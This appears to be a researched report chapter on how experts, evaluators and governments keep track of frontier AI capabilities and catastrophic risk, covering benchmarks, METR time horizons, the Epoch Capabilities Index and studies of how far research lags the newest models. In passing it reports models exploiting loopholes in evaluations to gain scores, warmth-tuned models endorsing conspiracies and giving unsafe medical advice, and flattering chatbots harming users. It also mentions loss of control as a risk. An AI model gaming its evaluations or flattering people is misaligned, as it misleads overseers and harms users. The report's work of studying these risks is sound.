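# How well experts keep track of frontier AI capabilities and catastrophic risks

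## What does keeping track of frontier AI involve, and who does it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and operating a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading models. People who keep track of frontier AI try to establish what these models can do, how fast they are improving, and whether they could contribute to harm on a very large scale.

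Governments met to discuss the subject at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which led to a recurring scientific review for policymakers, the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the second edition, in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

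### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions. Observers mostly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, is a set of very difficult questions from over 100 academic fields. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the leading systems answered about 25% of them correctly, up from about 5% at the start of 2025. The top score in the launch table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) was 74.2%. Observers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart.

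The 74.2% is a score "with tools". Every score depends on both the model and its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and computing effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so some of the rise from 25% to 74.2% may come from the set-up.

Safeguards can also make it harder to test what a model can do. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable blocks a request, an earlier Opus model answers it, so a member of the public who tests Fable on hacking could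 unintentionally measure the older model.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or loss of human control over AI systems. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most discussion of catastrophe concerns cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which they class as malicious use, and loss of control, which they class as a malfunction.

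### Nowcasting, forecasting and judging harm

"Keeping track" covers three tasks that people often treat as one. Nowcasting means estimating what AI systems can do today, which requires access to the newest models and a lot of testing. Forecasting means estimating what later systems will do, which also requires a view of what drives progress and whether that will last. Judging what harm could follow requires knowledge mostly from outside AI, such as which steps in growing a virus beginners usually fail at, or how quickly companies patch their software. A virologist may be excellent at this without keeping up with new AI models.

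METR, an independent organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, appears to have measured AI progress carefully but forecast it poorly. In 2026 its staff spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and few outsiders have been better placed to judge the current pace. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp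 of RSI?* gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, which overlaps with Greenblatt's forecast only at 1.3. However, Mowshowitz's is only one commentator's account of what people believed beforehand, and the forecast and the measurement may not refer to exactly the same quantity.

Experts can also misjudge harm when they already have the measurements. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic's staff presumably knew their model better than anyone at METR did, but METR faulted how they inferred the risk from the data.

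Sometimes that step cannot be completed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Who watches, and what they can see

What observers know depends largely on which models they can access, and when. Laboratory staff get access well before anyone else. METR's investigation covered three Anthropic models that were unreleased when it reported on 5 November 2026. Their training runs had ended in July, in August–September and in September–October. Rodriguez describes them as better than any model the public had seen.

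Independent evaluators get some of this early access by agreement. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies provide access and tokens (the units of text used to measure model use). In a progress report, METR (2025) widened its remit by announcing regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. These assess companies rather than individual models.

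Data organisations work mainly from public information. The best known, Epoch AI, runs benchmarks itself and collects results from developers and leaderboards. For the benchmarks it runs, it reports results only for models it can test, which excludes models that companies use only internally. Academic researchers are mostly in the same position. Those who need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, must use models whose developers publish them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months.

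The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, some of them before release. It also developed Inspect, open-source evaluation software that METR has adopted. Forecasting panels, which have no special access, ask domain experts (people with professional knowledge of a question's subject) and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) for probabilities and dates.

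Policymakers mostly receive information that the other groups have already analysed. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations review it. Writing and reviewing the report takes time. Bengio and colleagues conceded in October 2025 that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, and began to publish shorter updates between editions.

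| Group | What it observes | How soon | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Unreleased and released models, training, internal use | During training | System cards, risk reports, launch scores; much stays internal |
| Independent evaluators | Released models; some unreleased ones by agreement | From before release to weeks or months after | Capability measurements, reviews of companies' risk cases |
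| Government institutes | Released models; some unreleased ones by agreement | Often around release | Selected test results, trend reports, software |
| Data organisations | Public models and published scores | After release, once enough scores exist | Databases, indices, trend estimates |
| Academic researchers | Mostly released models, often those with open weights | After release | Papers and new benchmarks |
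| Forecasting panels | Public evidence | In survey rounds | Probabilities and dates |
| Policymakers | Briefings and syntheses from the other groups | Usually last | Rules, inquiries, official reports |

These groups are more connected than the table shows. The UK institute runs the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, one of the report's writers works at Epoch AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute contributed research for the report's forecasts. METR partners with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. This cooperation spreads knowledge quickly, but it probably also means that a mistake in one widely used measurement reaches several audiences at once.

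### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two such measurements recur in later chapters. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, and Epoch AI built its first version from nearly 40 benchmarks. The index helps compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, which have few informative tests in common because the old tests are too easy for the newer model and the new tests are too hard for the older one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

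Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The three numbers determine the score that one should expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates them more sharply, but over a narrower range. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

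Epoch estimates all these numbers at once from the benchmark results, without using release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch also warns that specialised models can score low even if they are very capable in their own field, that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that a model's score may change slightly when new results are added.

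The uncertainty in Epoch's scores is large compared with the pace of progress. In one 2026 table, Epoch gave GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. At the recent pace, frontier scores take about eight or nine months to rise by the width of that interval.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an AI agent's capability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, but for some METR has to use estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the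 task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also cannot necessarily do every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The test tasks are also tidy and self-contained, closer to what a new hire or freelancer might get than to the work of someone who knows a project well, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

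The length of task an AI agent can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Both statements can be true, because "reliably" implies a success rate well above 50%.

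Measuring a model's horizon also takes METR time, typically at least one to two weeks. METR has to set up access, choose the software that gives the model its tools, launch about 1,000 runs, and then look for cases in which the model gained its score by exploiting a loophole. It skips some models altogether, and its page listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Metavert checked the data on 6 October 2026 and found that the last logged update was from 8 May, when METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

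### The pace that observers have to match

Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. In September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several candidate curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

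The time horizon originally doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and estimates of the doubling time since then have mostly been near four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put it at 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put it at roughly four. The ECI offers a rough cross-check. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 14 to 15 points a year would imply a doubling every four months or slightly more.

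Both rates describe models that outsiders could test, and the newest evidence suggests that the frontier inside at least one company has moved faster. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting, but it was too early to tell. METR's figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate came in November and drew on the three unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The 1.9 figure does not translate directly into ECI points because METR used Anthropic's own version of the index.

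Even among public models, experts have little time to study the leader before another model overtakes it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, and that after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, so a study of the leading model that takes three months from first test to publication will usually come out after that model has lost the lead.

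## Who says that expertise is falling behind, and what exactly do they claim?

People who say that expertise is falling behind make several different claims. Some say that research is too slow. Others say that companies are secretive, that forecasts are bad, that researchers ignore the arguments about risk, or that governments are slow. These claims need different evidence, and one can accept any of them and reject the others. A study may still be useful if it appears after newer models have overtaken the one it examines, and its lateness alone does not show that experts have lost track of AI.

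### AI moves faster than research can

Bengio and colleagues claim that expertise is falling behind, and their own report is an example. It came out in February 2026 but covers evidence published before December 2025, so it was two months behind at release.

Working faster would not remove all of the delay, because some problems only become visible when people use a model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. This made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so checking only the benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

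However, research can lag behind AI and still be useful. Findings about last year's model often hold for this year's. Bengio and colleagues think that releasing more capable open-weight models may let more researchers study strong systems directly.

### A few companies hold most of the knowledge

Egan, Michaels and Withers write in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) that technical expertise "remains concentrated in a handful of companies" and that the US government is trying to catch up. They wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Government laboratories led the development of nuclear weapons, and the early internet grew out of military research, but private companies have dominated modern AI. By their figures, the United States has 74.4% of the world's AI computing power, and private companies own almost 94% of that.

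Bengio and colleagues give a more direct reason to think developers know more than outsiders than their money and hardware, which are only indirect evidence. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, and they don't publish much of it. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work either, because the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

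Egan and colleagues think AI companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks on their own, so the people who understand the models mostly work in different places from those who understand the threats. They also expect voluntary information-sharing to become less adequate as transparency gets more expensive for the companies.

### Progress keeps surprising experts

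The best-known version of this claim is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that major inventions often look decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to their inventors. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by how hard the problem feels to them.

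Two famous misses don't show how often experts are wrong. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but argues that the forecasters could not tell the two situations apart. His evidence from AI is weaker. He asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. Only two answered. One said that scores on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. A result of up to 70% followed within months, a big jump, but the forecast had not been proven wrong when Yudkowsky wrote.

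Yudkowsky also cites a 2017 survey in which some researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated in 121 years, while others, asked when machines would outperform people at every task, said 44 years. He takes the gap as a sign that people were guessing and giving socially acceptable answers. A reader of the essay suggested that the first group may have pushed the date out to stay consistent, because they had just estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations.

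The "fire alarm" in the title refers to Yudkowsky's stronger claim that AGI will have no equivalent of one. In a 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. With AGI, Yudkowsky expects that people will be able to argue about each warning sign until very near the end. Scored forecasts, which a later chapter covers, can show whether experts are surprised, but not whether they would agree on what a surprise means.

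### Researchers have not studied the arguments about risk

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine-learning researchers. He counted about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff on its team for aligning superhuman systems. He thought much of the specialists' own work was either too detached from real models or likely to fail once systems became too capable for humans to supervise. He still thought the problem was solvable, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years at about 5%.

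His totals are rough. The 300 came from someone else's post, and he extrapolated the 100,000 from the 30,000 people who attended one conference. More importantly, counting the people who work on the problem doesn't show how many understand it. A researcher who makes chips more efficient may know the arguments about catastrophic risk well and reject them. Yudkowsky comes closer to saying that expertise is falling behind when he says that most confident claims that AGI is far away aren't based on any model of future progress, but his point is about timing rather than danger. Finding out what researchers understand requires asking them, as Field's survey did.

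### Institutions act too late

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that governments learned about AI by calling experts together when something came up, which was too slow. They thought much of the delay was avoidable. Facial recognition and deepfakes had been in research and development for well over a decade, so governments could have followed them and prepared. They proposed that governments measure AI capabilities and impacts continuously, as they do inflation.

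Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did not adopt their 2021 proposal. Companies would deploy harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to deal with, unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried and ill-informed laws, and private money would fund monitoring that served commercial interests. These predictions are hard to judge because governments took up part of the advice, for example with Britain's AI Security Institute. The proposal was too modest for today's problem in one respect, because it limited governments to the access an ordinary customer gets, and they would learn nothing directly about unreleased models that way.

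Aschenbrenner expected institutions to react late but then move very fast. He compared 2023 to February 2020, when hardly anyone in America seemed worried about covid, weeks before the lockdowns. If he is right, slowness may be less of a problem than poor decisions made in a rush, which Whittlestone and Clark feared.

The table gives results that would count for or against each claim.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
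|---|---|---|
| AI moves faster than research can | Studies appear late, and their findings often fail on newer models | Findings about older models mostly hold for newer ones |
| A few companies hold most of the knowledge | Internal results regularly contradict what outsiders had concluded | Outsiders reach the same conclusions from public models |
| Progress keeps surprising experts | Outcomes fall outside experts' stated ranges much more often than they should | The ranges contain the outcomes about as often as experts said |
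| Researchers have not studied the arguments about risk | Most researchers cannot describe the main arguments | Most can describe them, including those who disagree |
| Institutions act too late | Serious harm follows a warning that left enough time to act | Institutions act before serious harm, or the delay costs little |

### The evidence dilemma

Slow research and slow institutions together produce the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. Suppose a government suspects that a new model has a dangerous capability. Tests before release do not reliably predict what will happen in use, and the developer may withhold relevant information. Months of real use would provide better evidence, but by then there will be newer models with different capabilities, so the government has to decide before it knows whether its suspicion is correct.

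If officials act early, their rules may miss the target. For example, some rules require extra precautions for models based on how much computing power was used to train them. But reasoning models also improve when they compute for longer before answering, so training compute has become a worse guide to capability. A rule that seemed sensible when officials drafted it can burden the wrong models for years.

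Egan and colleagues point out that effective safeguards take time to develop, so if the government waits for proof, the public will remain exposed even after the proof arrives. They also worry that an AI catastrophe could provoke a backlash like the one after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, accidents that set nuclear energy back for decades.

The dilemma is worst for measures that are costly and hard to reverse. The case for waiting is much weaker for measures that produce the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce some of these, such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Egan and colleagues also recommend contingency plans, which let officials work out a response in advance and use it only if the risk materialises.

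### The reply that AI is a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, offer the most developed alternative. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the argument of an essay from earlier that year. They say that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that many steps come between a new capability and its effects on society. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

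Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about the speed of capability development and want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody predicted. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to come "over decades" and writes that there is work to do on preparedness for catastrophic risks "but we're on track".

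Slow diffusion is more reassuring about jobs than about catastrophe. A system could do damage inside a laboratory before anyone deploys it, and a malicious user does not have to wait for others to adopt a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor rest their safety case mainly on a separate argument, that people can keep AI systems under control even without solving alignment, and that this does not look particularly hard. Someone could accept their economic claims and still reject this argument.

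They also concede much to the other side. They say that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted, did not happen. They think technical progress has been easier to foresee. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. His forecast is some evidence against the claim that progress surprises everyone, but he is only one forecaster, and it was not obvious in advance that he would succeed.

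### Do observers overreact to benchmarks?

Other critics think that observers are too easily impressed. Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 in response to alarm on social media after METR added Claude Mythos to its time-horizon graph. Even Peter Wildeford, whom Marcus considers a usually sober forecaster, worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's test is not designed well enough to justify how much people rely on it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that people who claim AGI has arrived mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world.

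These criticisms are good reasons to distrust a dramatic graph, and METR itself warns that its longest measurements are unreliable. But they give little reason to think that experts are keeping up, because if the leading measurements are misleading, observers know less about the strongest systems than they believe. The critics and the people they criticise mainly disagree about the direction of the error.

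### Disagreements about facts and about delay

Some of the dispute is about facts. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid path to superintelligence, expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this the biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near such a loop and that outside bottlenecks would prevent it from leading to superintelligence anyway. METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes "nowhere near" harder to defend, but does not show how much the bottlenecks matter. The two camps even disagree about things they can observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading, so Narayanan and Kapoor want much better measurement of the present and are developing a benchmark project of their own into an early warning system.

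Better measurement would not settle how much delay is acceptable. Yudkowsky, borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to react quickly to what happens instead of trying to prevent all harm, which means accepting some harm before they react. That is reasonable when society can recover from the harm and learn from it, but much less reasonable for mass deaths or a permanent loss of control.

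If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after the first reasoning models came out, hardly anyone was using them. A regulator that takes a year to respond is therefore far behind the technology but may be roughly level with the public. The pace of public adoption is probably the better guide for job losses, which require many employers to adopt AI, but it is the wrong guide for a biological attack, which might require only one capable group.

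## Do published studies test the systems that exist when they appear?

Most published studies test models that are older than the newest ones available when the studies appear. In 2026 two teams measured how far published studies trail the newest models, and both found that the gap is growing. The size of the gap is much less certain, because it depends on when researchers ran their tests and which model they meant by "ChatGPT".

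### The gap in capability

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They screened 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A DeepSeek language model sorted the records, and two people checked a sample of its work.

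Each paper's gap is the difference in ECI score between the most capable model it tested and the best public model at the time of the test. Across the 12,668 papers with enough data, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of papers tested the best model available. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

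The gap between the tested models and the frontier grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so researchers moved to better models at only about two-thirds of the frontier's pace.

However, the gap did not grow steadily. The median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The dip probably has more to do with GPT-4 than with any change in researchers' habits. GPT-4 was the leading model for a long time, so someone who tested it in late 2023 and published in 2024 had used nearly the best model available. Once new leaders began to appear every few weeks, researchers working at the same pace fell far behind. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

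### Older models, cheaper models and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. Researchers may test an old model. They may test a cheaper model when its developer already sells a stronger one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Or they may not report the settings, so readers can't tell whether the model could use tools or reason at length before answering. The ECI gap reflects age and price tier combined, but not settings.

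Their estimate for cheaper models is sensitive to a single release date. They looked at 4,014 papers where the tested model's family included a stronger model released within 90 days of it, and found a median difference of 12.63 points. For 2,588 of those papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts it one day outside the window, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54. The difference also had to be positive, because they only counted papers for which a stronger model existed.

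Only 36 of 3,052 full texts reported every model setting that applied. Among studies of models that can reason, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether researchers had switched reasoning on.

To illustrate how much this could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. They apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools, and end at 9.9%. Six of the steps are estimates, and several also involve switching to a different model, so the drop can't be attributed to settings alone.

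Many researchers also describe their results too broadly. In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, they draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model they tested, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Suppose a team tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, finds that it is bad at diagnosis, and writes in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract can't tell that the team tested a cheap model in a weak set-up.

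### How many months is that?

At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, a gap of 10.45 points is a little over eight months:

10.45 / 15 × 12 ≈ 8.4 months

This conversion is rough. The frontier rose more slowly early in the period, and at its average pace of 12.5 points a year the same gap is ten months. The frontier also moves in jumps. A cheap model can be well below the frontier at release, so part of the gap isn't delay. Still, ten months fits with a separate estimate. When Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether their search had missed papers, they used a cruder measure in months, which put the median paper 10.3 months behind.

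All these figures refer to the time of the test. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Readers care more about the gap on the day a paper appears. Setting the assumed delay to zero approximates that gap at 14.84 points, or about a year.

| When researchers ran the test | Median gap in ECI points | Months at 15 points a year | Months at 12.5 points a year |
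|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication (assumed) | 14.84 | 12 | 14 |
| 180 days before publication (assumed) | 10.45 | 8 | 10 |
| 365 days before publication (assumed) | 3.83 | 3 | 4 |
| On the date stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 | 3 | 3 |

The 746 papers in the last row give the best reason to doubt the headline figure. Their median gap is only a third of that figure, and calculating it requires no assumption about timing, because these papers all state their test date and used a model with an ECI score.

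These papers may be unusual, because they come from the quarter of the collection for which Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text. That quarter contains relatively many papers from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was small in 2024. Alternatively, researchers may pick fairly current models but typically finish testing much more than 180 days before they publish, so the models age during writing and peer review. Assuming a full year instead of 180 days gives nearly the same gap as the stated dates do. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but under either one the papers were further behind by the time anyone read them.

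The other weak point is the handling of "ChatGPT", a name OpenAI has used for many models. When researchers gave no version, Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did for 1,897 of the 12,668 papers. The full text of 189 of these named the actual model, which was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 cases and never less capable. Correcting those 189 left the overall median unchanged, but they are only a tenth of the ambiguous papers. Leaving out every paper with an unversioned "ChatGPT" lowers the median to 7.49. Assuming instead that the name always meant the best model then available in ChatGPT lowers it to 2.21.

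The median gap stayed above zero in every version of the analysis, so it's safe to say that the typical paper tested a model below the frontier, but not that the model was ten points below.

### The age of the models in medical research

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the age of the models studied instead of their capability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. In about half, the title or abstract named a model that the researchers could date. For these, they calculated the evaluation lag, the time from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication. The mean lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

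Some of that rise was unavoidable. ChatGPT was a few months old in early 2023, so nobody could have published on a two-year-old version of it. A model that its developer no longer updates also gets older every quarter, so if researchers had kept studying the same models in the same proportions, the mean lag would have risen without anyone becoming slower.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had never changed their mix of models. They fixed each model family's share of the studies at its 2023 level and let the lag within each family change as it really did. In this counterfactual, the mean lag grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reaches 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The actual growth was 0.329 quarters per quarter. The share of the ageing that researchers offset by moving to newer families is then

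1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%. An offset of 100% would have kept the lag constant, and 0% would mean that researchers never switched. The counterfactual grows by less than one quarter per quarter because some families, such as GPT-4 and Claude, kept getting new releases. Studies that named only discontinued families aged by 1.06 quarters per quarter, almost exactly as they should, which suggests that the method works.

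The lag estimate has errors in both directions. The list of release dates stops at the end of 2025, so a 2026 study of a new Claude model can look up to two quarters out of date. Unversioned mentions of "ChatGPT" again count as GPT-3.5, which can also overstate the lag. But a study that names GPT-4 is counted as using the latest GPT-4 release available when it was published, which understates the lag if it used an earlier one. If every study had used the first release of each family it named, the lag would have grown about twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter.

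Bin Tareaf and colleagues also registered their study only after finishing the analysis. They say so and have published their code and data, but the registration can't show which choices they made before seeing the results.

### Why do randomised trials lag most?

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to use a tool or go without it, which gives the best evidence on whether the tool helps. Only 84 of the 11,628 medical records were randomised trials. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. In 36 of the 58 trials that named a datable model (62%), the newest model came from a discontinued family, compared with 16% for preprints.

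Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag mainly because researchers choose old models, which they could stop doing. They reject the explanation that trials lag because they typically take one to two years from design to publication. In the 22 trials that named a model family still in development, the models were no older than those in other kinds of study (the difference was 0.02 quarters).

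That conclusion doesn't follow, because their measure of lag hides the time a trial takes. Suppose a team started a trial with GPT-4 in 2023 and published in mid-2025. Their method would count this as a test of GPT-4.1, which was released the same quarter as the paper, and record a lag of zero. Any trial of a model family still in development would look current under this rule, however long the trial took. And a team that started with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 picked a current model that was discontinued while the trial was running.

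The 62% is probably too high as well. Half of the trials had no model version in the title or abstract, and any that mentioned only "ChatGPT" were counted as tests of GPT-3.5. In the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor checked, most such papers had used a better model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues go too far when they say that half of the randomised evidence can't be attributed to a specific model version, because the version may well appear in the methods sections, which they didn't read.

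Trials could still test newer models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to the newest model when they register a trial and plan for replacing it later. This would help whether the lag comes from slow trials or poor choices of model, although swapping models partway through would make it harder to tell which one produced the result.

### Does an old model make a study wrong?

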